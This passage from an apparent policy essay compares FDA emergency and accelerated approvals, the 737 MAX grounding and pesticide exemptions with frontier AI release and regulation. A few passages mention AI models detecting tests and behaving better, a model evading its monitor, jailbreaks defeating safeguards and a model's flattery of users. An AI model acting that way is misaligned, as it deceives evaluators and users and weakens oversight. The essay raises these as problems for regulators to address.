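"May be effective" is a low standard. FDA decides case by case, and the evidence can include experiments on animals or cells in a dish. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) counted more than 400 COVID-19 authorisations by 8 March 2021, for products from ventilators to vaccines, and found that the kinds of evidence behind them varied. Emergency authorisation is therefore a poor guide to how well a product has been tested.

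FDA attaches conditions to an emergency authorisation. As far as the emergency allows, it must ensure that people learn what is known and unknown about an unapproved product and that they can refuse it. It must also arrange for someone to monitor and report harmful effects. FDA can revoke the authorisation if the product no longer meets the criteria, for instance because new data suggest that it doesn't work.

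The European Union's nearest equivalent is the conditional marketing authorisation, under Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006. The product must address an unmet medical need, and its benefits must already outweigh its risks on the incomplete data available. The benefit of having it immediately must also outweigh the risk from the missing data. The company must supply those data later, and the authorisation must be renewed every year. It is a marketing licence, whereas the American emergency route permits the use of a product that remains unapproved.

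The United States has another early route, accelerated approval, which FDA has used since 1992, mostly for cancer drugs. It relies on surrogate measures, such as tumour shrinkage, in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as living longer. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit.

| Route | Evidence of benefit at the start | What happens afterwards |
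|---|---|---|
| US emergency use authorisation | Reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" | Monitoring, until the emergency declaration ends or FDA revokes the authorisation |
| US accelerated approval | An effect on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit | A confirmatory trial, after which FDA can convert or withdraw the approval |
| EU conditional authorisation | Benefits outweigh risks on incomplete data | Further studies and a renewal every year |
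| Full US drug approval | Substantial evidence from well-controlled studies | Monitoring, with no expiry date |

### How the vaccine trials saved time

The FDA set a much higher standard for COVID-19 vaccines than the law required, because millions of healthy people would take them. It published this standard in October 2020 and revised it in *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021). A company needed at least one well-designed phase 3 trial, the large final-stage test of whether a product works. The vaccine had to prevent at least 50% of cases, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%.

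FDA also wanted a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose, and at least one month's data on serious side effects from well over 3,000 vaccinated people. It usually expected at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group, which received dummy injections. Some earlier experimental vaccines had worsened the disease they targeted, and comparing severe cases between the groups would help show whether a COVID-19 vaccine did the same.

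The companies saved time by overlapping steps that they would normally take in sequence. Pfizer and BioNTech combined phases 2 and 3 into a single trial with 43,548 volunteers at 152 sites, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*. Manufacturers made large quantities of vaccine before they knew whether it worked, and governments bore much of the financial risk through subsidies and advance orders. The FDA asked for manufacturing details at least a month before each application, so its staff could start checking them while the trial was still running.

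The FDA kept the steps that made the evidence trustworthy. The trials still assigned people at random to the vaccine or a placebo, without telling them which they had received. The FDA generally expected at least three production batches from each factory to show consistent quality, and it planned a public meeting of outside advisers before any authorisation. Working in parallel risked wasting money on a vaccine that failed, but it didn't make the trial results less reliable.

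The pandemic itself also made the trials faster. A vaccine trial has to wait for people to catch the disease, and in 2020 they were catching it quickly. Pfizer's trial began in late July. By mid-November, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had developed COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose (*nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* gives the counts). The groups were almost exactly the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was about

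1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%.

The 95% interval ran from 90.3% to 97.6%, far above the FDA's minimum. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people, or years of waiting, to reach 170 cases.

### Why two months

FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The European Commission granted a conditional authorisation ten days later. The requirement for two months of follow-up had been one of the most disputed parts of the process. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) mentions reports that the White House had tried to block the stricter guidance. CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* pointed out that the rule made it unlikely that any vaccine would be ready before the presidential election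 in November.

Two FDA vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), defended the rule in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They explained that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months gives doctors time to notice and investigate them. The early antibody response also peaks within about four weeks, so a vaccine that protects only very briefly might start to fail in the second month.

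The two-month follow-up was an acknowledged compromise. FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up before it licenses a vaccine, and a median of three years or more is not unusual in trials of shingles vaccines. Some of the COVID-19 vaccines also used technologies not used in any previously licensed vaccine, which was an argument for waiting longer. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data. Some of FDA's outside advisers thought two months was too short, according to slides from FDA (2020).

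In December 2020, there was strong evidence that the Pfizer vaccine prevented COVID-19 for about two months and that common side effects were tolerable. Nobody could yet know how long protection would last. There was also little evidence about how the vaccine affected transmission, pregnant women or children.

The trial also left rare harms uncertain. By the rule of three, if none of the roughly 21,700 vaccinated volunteers had a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 138 per million. Researchers later found that the vaccine sometimes caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Oster and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2022 that the highest rate, among boys aged 16 and 17 after their second dose, was about 106 per million. Pfizer's trial included few boys of that age, and it could have missed the side effect even if all the vaccinated volunteers had been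 in that group.

In 2021, Thomas and colleagues reported later results from the trial, which showed that efficacy had fallen from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% after four to six months. They could measure this decline because Pfizer had kept a placebo group for some time after the authorisation. The FDA had asked companies to do so for as long as feasible, and had said that authorisation alone was not a reason to end the comparison.

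But volunteers who had received a placebo now had a strong reason to want the vaccine. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that vaccinating them made a long-term blinded comparison impossible. An early authorisation can thus remove the means of collecting later evidence, even though it exposes far more people to the product. Pfizer did collect six months of data, which contributed to the FDA's full approval of the vaccine on 23 August 2021, more than eight months after the emergency authorisation.

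### Six cases among 6.8 million doses

The trial of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, made by its subsidiary Janssen, shows what a large, well-run trial can miss. The company began enrolling people on 21 September 2020 and randomly assigned 44,325 to one dose of the vaccine or a placebo (*Neutralizing antibody correlate of protection against severe-critical COVID-19*). The main analysis covered 19,630 vaccinated people and 19,691 on placebo, with a median follow-up of 58 days (*SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and the Bridge between First and Fourth Dose*). The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021.

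According to a timeline from CDC (2021), the US public health agency, vaccination began on 2 March, and on 19 March the national reporting system for vaccine side effects received the first report of a clot in the veins that drain the brain combined with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot. On 13 April, CDC and FDA (2021) recommended a pause because of six such cases among more than 6.8 million doses. The pause came 25 days after the first report and six weeks after the first vaccinations.

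Six cases were enough to justify a pause because they were distinctive. The patients had both clots and low platelets, which rarely occur together. All six were women aged 18 to 48, and their symptoms had started 6 to 13 days after vaccination. European doctors had just described similar clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a related technology. Doctors also needed to know at once that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

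The estimated rate rose as investigators looked further. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) reports the April total, and slides by Oliver (2021) give the figures up to the end of August.

| Count | Cases | Doses given | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the pause, 13 April | 6 | 6.8 million | 0.9 |
| Late April | 17 | 7.98 million | 2.1 |
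| Through 31 August | 54 | About 14 million | 3.8 |

Chance alone would not explain this increase. Six cases in 6.8 million doses are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 to 1.9 per million, and the August figure is twice the top of that range. The early count left out clots elsewhere in the body and cases in people vaccinated too recently to have fallen ill yet. Doctors who had read about the condition were also more likely to recognise and report it. An early rate from a reporting system like this one is therefore likely to be too low.

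At 3.8 cases per million, the expected number of cases among the trial's 19,630 vaccinated people was about 0.075, which gives a 7% chance of seeing at least one. One did occur. Johnson & Johnson paused the trial in October 2020 after a 25-year-old man developed a clot in the brain, and later tests linked his illness to the same syndrome. But with one case in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group, investigators had no good way to tell a side effect from a coincidence.

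The clots appeared within about two weeks of vaccination, so detecting them required a larger trial rather than a longer one. The trial would have needed about 780,000 vaccinated people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The American vaccination campaign reached that many people every five days on average.

The reporting system was much less useful for common illnesses. Shay and colleagues describe 88 reports of deaths after the vaccine. In 34 of them, the reviewers knew only that the person had been found dead, and they had death certificates for 12 of the 88. Apart from three people with the clotting syndrome, they found no deaths that seemed linked to the vaccine. But if the vaccine had slightly increased deaths from heart attacks, which are common anyway, these reports would probably not have revealed it.

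### Resuming with a warning

The pause lasted ten days. CDC's advisory committee compared the risk of clots with the COVID-19 cases the vaccine would prevent, and on 23 April it recommended resuming vaccination for all adults (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). FDA added a warning about the clots.

The committee used a model, summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, in which resuming vaccination at half its earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths over six months and cause an expected 26 clotting cases. The balance was much closer for women aged 18 to 49, among whom a million doses would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths but cause about seven clotting cases. Three of the first 17 patients with clotting had died, so seven cases might mean one death.

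The committee could have restricted the vaccine to older people or to men. Instead, it kept the vaccine available to everyone and accepted a known risk to younger women, many of whom could have taken a different vaccine. This became harder to justify as supplies of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines grew. In December 2021, with nine deaths from the clots on record, the committee recommended those vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. In May 2022, the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one. An emergency authorisation depends on both the estimated risk and the availability of alternatives, and both had increased since April 2021.

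### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA had much weaker evidence when it authorised hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine on 28 March 2020 for some hospital patients with COVID-19. Doctors had used both drugs against malaria for decades, so they knew the common side effects. The evidence that the drugs worked against COVID-19 came from laboratory experiments on cells and reports on small groups of patients.

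The best-known report, by Gautret and colleagues in France, compared 26 treated patients with 16 untreated ones, without random assignment. The researchers left six treated patients out of the analysis, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. The main outcome was whether the virus was still detectable in the nose after six days, a surrogate for recovery. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024.

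No randomised trial had been large enough to measure deaths. If 25% of hospital patients die without the drug, a trial needs about 1,090 patients in each group to detect a fall to 20%, by the formula used earlier for the trial of laboratory novices. Studies of a few dozen patients could not have settled the question even if they had been better designed.

Researchers in Britain were already running such a trial, RECOVERY, which tested several possible COVID-19 treatments. It began assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine on 25 March, three days before the American authorisation, and stopped doing so on 5 June because the drug was not helping. In the published results, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 3% reduction in the death rate to a 23% increase, which all but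 rules out a useful benefit.

FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it. It had concluded that the recommended doses were unlikely to have any effect on the virus, and that the risk of serious heart problems outweighed any remaining benefit. Researchers collected the missing evidence in ten weeks because hospitals were full of patients and the outcome, death within 28 days, was quick to measure. FDA could have restricted the drugs to randomised trials during that time. This would have denied them to some patients whose doctors had nothing else to offer, but would have produced an answer sooner and exposed fewer people to the side effects.

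### Antibody tests

Antibody tests look for signs of a past infection in the blood. On 16 March 2020, FDA decided to let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without an emergency authorisation. A company had to check its own test, notify FDA and state on the label that FDA had not reviewed it. FDA wanted tests available quickly, and considered antibody tests less risky than tests for a current infection because doctors were not supposed to rely on them alone to diagnose COVID-19.

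Many poor tests reached the market. Whitman and colleagues (2020) tried a dozen tests on blood taken before the pandemic, so any positive result had to be wrong. The false positive rate ranged from zero for the best test to 16% for the worst.

Errors of this size matter when few people have had the disease. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people have been infected, and that a test is positive for 90% of them and negative for 95% of everyone else. It gives 450 true positives and 475 false ones, so just over half of the people who test positive were never infected. If the test is negative for only 84% of uninfected people, it gives 1,520 false positives, and more than three quarters of positive results are wrong. People with false positives might take risks because they believe they are immune.

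On 4 May, seven weeks after the original decision, FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten business days and to meet minimums of 90% and 95% on those two measures. It eventually removed more than 200 tests from the list on its website. Shuren and Stenzel, two of the FDA officials responsible for tests, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the March policy was "flawed".

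The missing evidence could have been gathered quickly. The US National Cancer Institute later checked tests for FDA on a standard set of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. A laboratory that has the samples can run all 110 in a day or two. Even a perfect score on the 80 negative samples would show only, with 95% confidence, that a test wrongly flags fewer than about 4% of uninfected people, but that is enough to exclude the worst products. By contrast, it took many months of following people to learn whether antibodies protect against reinfection, and for how long.

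### How accelerated approvals turned out

Accelerated approval has a much longer record than the COVID-19 authorisations. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, *JAMA*, 2024) examined what happened to cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2023. For 46 uses of these drugs, more than five years had passed since the accelerated approval.

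| Outcome after more than five years | Number of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still unresolved | 7 | 15% |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer life or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |

The last row overlaps with the others. FDA converted 29 uses, but only 20 uses overall had a demonstrated benefit, so it converted at least nine without evidence that patients lived longer or better.

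FDA often based these conversions on another surrogate measure. Of all 48 uses it had converted by the end of the study, including more recent ones, 19 had evidence of longer survival. Another 21 had evidence of longer progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies. For seven, the evidence was how many patients had tumours that shrank, in some cases with data on how long the effect lasted. FDA converted the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory trial.

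The other 57% of the drugs may still be useful. Some trials were unfinished, and a survival benefit can be hard to detect when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug after their cancer grows. Early approval can also save lives when the surrogate correctly predicts a benefit to patients. Imatinib, a drug for a form of leukaemia, received accelerated approval in 2001 because it removed signs of the disease from the blood and bone marrow. Longer trials confirmed that most patients taking it survived for many years.

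But the 43% figure is sobering for a patient deciding whether to take a newly approved drug, because the early data can make each drug look promising without showing which ones will turn out like imatinib.

### Why surrogate measures mislead

A surrogate is useful because it changes sooner than the outcome that matters. Doctors can see a tumour shrink within weeks, while a difference in survival may take years to appear. But even when the two are linked in untreated patients, a drug that changes the surrogate may not improve the outcome.

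In the classic example, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers took about 1,500 such patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to continue on encainide or flecainide or to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Echt and colleagues, 1991). The drugs improved the surrogate, irregular beats, but more than doubled the death rate because they could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

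A cancer drug can likewise shrink tumours while its side effects shorten lives, or shrink them only briefly before the surviving cells grow back. In February 2021, FDA gave accelerated approval to melphalan flufenamide, a drug for a blood cancer called multiple myeloma, after about a quarter of 97 patients responded to it. In the confirmatory trial, patients on the drug did better on the surrogate measure, going a median of 6.8 months before their disease worsened, against 4.9 months for patients on an existing treatment. But they died sooner, after a median of about 20 months against 25. The difference in survival could have been due to chance, but the trial provided no evidence that the drug helped people live longer.

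Researchers can test a surrogate by checking across many past trials whether drugs with larger effects on it also had larger effects on survival. This requires years of completed trials, and the relationship may not hold for a drug that works in a new way. Surrogates are therefore least proven for the most novel products, where regulators are often under the most pressure to use them.

### Deadlines and withdrawal

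Accelerated approval depends on companies finishing their confirmatory trials and on the FDA acting on the results. Companies have little commercial reason to hurry, since they can already sell the drug and a bad result could end its sales. Recruiting also becomes harder after approval, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor may refuse to risk being assigned to the comparison group.

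Withdrawing an FDA approval used to be slow because companies could contest it at length. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births, received accelerated approval in February 2011. In 2019, its confirmatory trial found no benefit. FDA proposed withdrawing the drug the following year, but the company objected, and the withdrawal became final only in April 2023, after doctors had been able to prescribe the drug for twelve years.

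A law passed in December 2022 lets FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report on progress every six months and gives FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. FDA first used this procedure for melphalan flufenamide, which the company had stopped selling in the United States in October 2021 but later tried to keep approved. FDA made the withdrawal final in February 2024, two and a half years after it had warned doctors about the survival results.

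Liu and colleagues found that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over the period they studied, a sign that the system was speeding up even before the new law could have had much effect. The time to conversion, however, rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

Emergency authorisations are much easier to end than approvals. FDA revoked the one for hydroxychloroquine ten days after the announcement of the RECOVERY trial's result, without the hearings that a company can demand before losing an approval. Revocation was also easier because the authorisation covered drugs donated to a government stockpile, so no company depended on sales under it.

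## Urgent decisions about aircraft and pesticides, and how AI compares

Some urgent decisions concern products that people already use. When a new type of aircraft crashes, regulators have to decide within days whether other aircraft of that type may keep flying, long before the investigation ends.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and very few pilots knew it existed.

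The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, learned the main facts within a week. According to its later account (FAA, 2020), Indonesian investigators shared flight recorder data on 4 November, which showed false readings from the sensor and repeated movements of the stabiliser. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It regarded the directive as temporary and told Boeing to change the software.

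The directive didn't mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft because it wasn't in pilots' manuals and might confuse them in an emergency, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the symptoms of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots took longer to diagnose it. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, after many of them had asked for more information.

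In December, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a 4,800-aircraft fleet, even with the directive in force. The FAA's threshold for mandatory action is 0.02 crashes, according to The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state. The agency had already decided that the software had to change, but it let the aircraft keep flying while it waited for the fix, which it expected by July 2019.

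The short-term risk was much smaller than the estimate of 15 crashes suggests. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. If the fleet averaged 400 aircraft over the eight months until July, the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 3%. Some officials might accept that risk for a few months, though it is high by the standards of modern aviation.

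But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS misfired. If the true figure was one in ten, the chance of a crash by July rises to about 25%, and if it was one in two, to about 75%.

The FAA had little basis for its figure. It knew of two crews who had faced the fault, on consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, so the FAA concluded that an average crew could cope. The second crew crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance that at least one of these two would fail was about 2%. This calculation is a little unfair, because the FAA might never have heard of other crews who coped. Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012, whereas FAA guidance assumed four. Boeing could find no record of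 having told the FAA.

A panel of the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the FAA's method, though the agency refused to discuss the MAX estimate with the panel. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that for a different aircraft problem he asked several pilots how often crews would respond wrongly. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on one in 100. The panel recommended independent review of such estimates and noted that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

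The FAA could have gathered the missing evidence within weeks by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator and triggering the fault without warning them. If one crew in four failed, a test with ten crews would have had a 94% chance of showing at least one failure. Showing that fewer than one crew in 100 failed would have taken about 300 crews with no failures (the rule of three), but the FAA didn't need that precision to find out whether its assumption was badly wrong.

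On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft since the first crash, bringing the fleet to 387. On 11 March, the FAA said it had no data to justify any action. While the agency waited for more data, an FAA engineer estimated in a draft analysis that the risk of deaths was 13 times the agency's standard, according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage had linked the two crashes and every other country had already grounded it.

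After the MAX, a new aircraft, crashed twice in five months, the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause before grounding it. Other regulators wanted to rule out a common cause before letting it fly, which was the better rule in those circumstances. HSToday reports that the US Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA had broadly followed its own procedures, so the fault lay partly in those procedures.

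### Twenty months on the ground

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, sixteen months after the date it originally expected for the software fix. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) describes it as the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and stay off if they disagreed by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limited MCAS to one activation each time the nose rose too high, and ensured that pilots could still control the aircraft afterwards. The work took so long partly because the FAA widened its review and found further problems. One was a very unlikely computer fault that pilots would have had to correct quickly. Boeing also found that some wires were closer together than the rules allowed. A quick fix to MCAS alone would have left both problems in place.

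The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and analysed over 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. Pilots and officials from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the changes and the proposed training. Before carrying passengers, each airline had to install the new software, test both sensors on every aircraft and train its pilots. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) adds that FAA staff would inspect in person every MAX built during the grounding.

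METR spent about 1,100 hours over eleven weeks at Anthropic. The FAA spent more than fifty times as many hours on changes to one aircraft, whose designers, unlike the developers of an AI model, could explain what each part was for.

### Permission for one pest in one place

In the United States, a company normally has to register each use of a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If an unexpected pest threatens a crop and no registered product works, the agency can allow an unregistered use for a limited time. EPA's *Pesticide Emergency Exemptions* explains that only state and federal agencies can request an exemption. A farmer who needs one has to persuade the state's pesticide agency to apply.

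| Type of exemption | Purpose | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | To prevent a significant economic loss or environmental harm | One year |
| Public health | To control a pest that threatens people's health | One year |
| Quarantine | To keep out an invasive species or stop it spreading | Three years |
| Crisis | To act before EPA can decide on one of the other types | 15 days |

EPA does not commit to deciding within a fixed number of days. It checks that the emergency is real, then assesses the risks to people who eat the food, to farm workers and to wildlife. This takes longer if the pesticide contains a new active ingredient or if EPA needs more data. A crisis exemption is the fastest route. An earlier version of EPA's *Pesticide Emergency Exemptions* describes a "cursory review" before spraying starts, during which EPA can still refuse. If the state also files a full application,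 spraying can continue past the 15 days until EPA decides.

EPA can decide quickly because each exemption allows only limited use of a pesticide. An application states where farmers will spray, how much land they will cover, how much pesticide they will apply and how many times. EPA also sets a temporary limit on residues in food. A mistake therefore affects a known area for a known time, and the exemption expires without anyone having to prove harm. *40 CFR Part 166* also requires reports on the use and lets EPA change or revoke an exemption early.

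The system is weaker at checking whether its decisions were right. EPA's inspector general recommended that the agency measure the effects of those decisions on health and the environment. The responsible office replied that such measures were neither appropriate nor feasible, according to the EHS Daily Advisor. A narrow permission limits the damage from a bad decision, but EPA may repeat the mistake if nobody measures the damage.

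### Six conditions for acting on less evidence

These cases and the emergency authorisations of medicines suggest six conditions that make it reasonable to allow a product before the usual evidence is complete. Few cases meet all six. A typical frontier release fully meets at most one, the ability to withdraw the product, and only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

| Condition | Emergency medicine | Pesticide exemption | 737 MAX after the first crash | Frontier AI release |
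|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pressing need | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Knowledge of how the product works | Varies | Usually good | Good for the aircraft, poor for pilots' response to MCAS | Limited |
| A defined population and use | Yes | Yes, down to the area and dose | Yes | Only with restricted access |
| A measured outcome | Good for vaccines, poor for hydroxychloroquine | Weak | Crashes, which come too late | For some harms |
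| A duty to keep collecting evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited |
| Power to withdraw | Yes | Yes, and permission expires anyway | Yes | Only if the developer hosts the model |

The FDA can authorise a medicine in an emergency only if patients have no adequate alternative. Users of a new AI model nearly always have an alternative, because the previous model still works. Few people would have suffered serious harm if Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 a month later. The case for releasing Claude Mythos Preview urgently was stronger, because its first users needed time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. That need justified giving the model to defenders, as Anthropic did, but not releasing it to everyone.

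Officials also argue that the country needs fast releases. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken America's lead over China, according to *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026). That may be a reason to keep the whole approval process short, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release a particular model, because it would support releasing a dangerous model as much as a safe one.

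An AI developer knows how it trained a model but can explain only a small part of what the model learned. The developer relies heavily on experience with earlier models, as Boeing and the FAA relied on fifty years of experience with the 737. That experience was sound for most of the aircraft but misleading about MCAS, the new flight-control software. Boeing's engineers could at least identify MCAS as new, whereas nobody can list everything that changed between two generations of a language model.

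**A defined population and use.** Almost anyone can use a public model for almost anything, including uses its developer has not thought of. Developers come closer to a defined population and use when they offer the riskiest abilities only to selected customers, as OpenAI does with some of its help for security professionals.

Developers can count bad actions in simulated work, measure how long experts need to find a jailbreak, and check some forecasts against real use. Most of these measurements are surrogates for harm, much as tumour shrinkage is a surrogate for survival in cancer trials. Nobody has shown that a model with half as many serious flags causes half as much harm. For the gravest risks, such as losing control of a model, evaluators have not agreed on a surrogate.

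**A duty to keep collecting evidence.** The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to track and report serious incidents. This duty covers only incidents that someone notices. It doesn't require a developer to follow users for a year, as a regulator might require of a vaccine manufacturer. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary cooperation before release, and the outside audits that six companies have promised are also voluntary.

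### What a developer can and cannot take back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than almost any physical product. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o after deciding to do so. This speed is a serious argument for accepting less evidence before releasing a hosted model than before approving a drug.

The argument depends on someone noticing the problem. Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery within days, but the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers lasted eleven months, and being able to fix it in an afternoon didn't help until someone found it. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo any harm it has already done, such as helping someone steal data or leaving a subtle flaw in a bank's software.

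Who can order a withdrawal also matters. The FAA could ground the MAX over Boeing's objections, and the FDA can revoke an emergency authorisation. The US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. A regulator with a specific power to suspend the model could have acted more precisely, for example by blocking only its help with hacking.

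None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. The FAA could find every American MAX because each aircraft has a registered owner, and owners can't copy their aircraft. Nobody keeps a list of people who have downloaded a model, and they can share altered copies under other names. The developer can take down its own copy and change the licence, but neither step will stop people who intend harm. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a hosted model.

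The risk from a published model can also grow after release if someone builds better supporting software for it, as Booz Allen did in its hacking test. The developer of a hosted model can respond with a new filter. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs evidence beforehand about what people will be able to do with the model in several years, which is much harder to get.

Supporters of downloadable models reply that publishing weights lets independent researchers study a model for years, without the caps and deadlines that make hosted models difficult to test. They also argue that a new model adds little risk if equally capable ones are already available. Both points are sound, and the second can be checked within weeks by comparing the models. But the second point does not support publishing a model that is clearly more capable than any other available for download. The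 developer of such a model could first host it for six months or a year and publish the weights only if no serious problem had appeared. This would delay the benefits for researchers, but it is the only way to observe wide use while the model can still be withdrawn.

### Objections to the comparison

A trial can test whether a drug works for its indication, meaning a stated use in stated patients, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell give the difficulty of defining the product as one of the main reasons drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly.

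A regulator could approve particular abilities for particular users, as EPA approves a particular pesticide for a particular crop. Everyone could use a model for writing and translation, while only vetted companies could use it to attack test networks. But these limits would depend on safeguards that skilled testers regularly break. A farmer who breaks the rules can misuse a pesticide only on land within reach, while a published jailbreak works for everyone who reads it.

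Another objection is that a model, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, may detect signs that it is being tested and behave better. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and reduce their emissions during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, and European regulators then added road tests to their requirements. Monitoring models in real use serves the same purpose but is harder to do well. Judging whether an action was deceptive is more difficult than measuring exhaust gas, and a capable model may also detect the monitor.

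Frequent new versions make the comparison difficult too, since a two-year approval process would certify models that were already obsolete. Aviation regulators deal with this by concentrating on what has changed, and the FAA certified the MAX by amending an existing certificate. But the MAX's MCAS software shows the risk of this method. Boeing changed the software during flight testing, after it had finished analysing what would happen if parts of the system failed, and decided it didn't need to repeat the analysis. The House committee found that even after the first crash, Boeing considered this compliant with the rules.

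OpenAI's late repairs to GPT-5.5's safeguards raised the same problem, because the earlier tests covered the system as it was before the repairs. A faster approval process for new versions would need to require retesting of any safety measure that is changed, however close the launch is.

### Proposals for an AI regulator

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the most direct copy of drug and aircraft approval, but only for the largest AI projects. A developer would need a regulator's permission before a large training run and again before deployment, and would have to monitor the model afterwards. Requiring permission before training addresses Marius Hobbhahn's objection that tests just before release come too late. The report concedes that the regulator would first need better ways to test models and decide when one is ready, and it recommends several further steps before approval rules apply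 to frontier models.

The American government rejected this kind of licence in July 2026, when Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Two weeks later, the administration was considering an independent body, with input from the industry, to vet the safety of models (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The idea followed complaints about the government's recent curbs on new models (PYMNTS, *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models*, 2026).

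Officials had in mind the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. Such a body could hire specialists at market salaries and change its tests faster than a government department can change regulations, but it might be too close to the companies it regulates. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that such a body's effectiveness would depend on design choices the government had not yet made.

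Other critics distrust the government's approach more generally. In May, before the FINRA idea appeared, Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) accused the administration of scrapping existing oversight and then rushing to rebuild a sloppier version.

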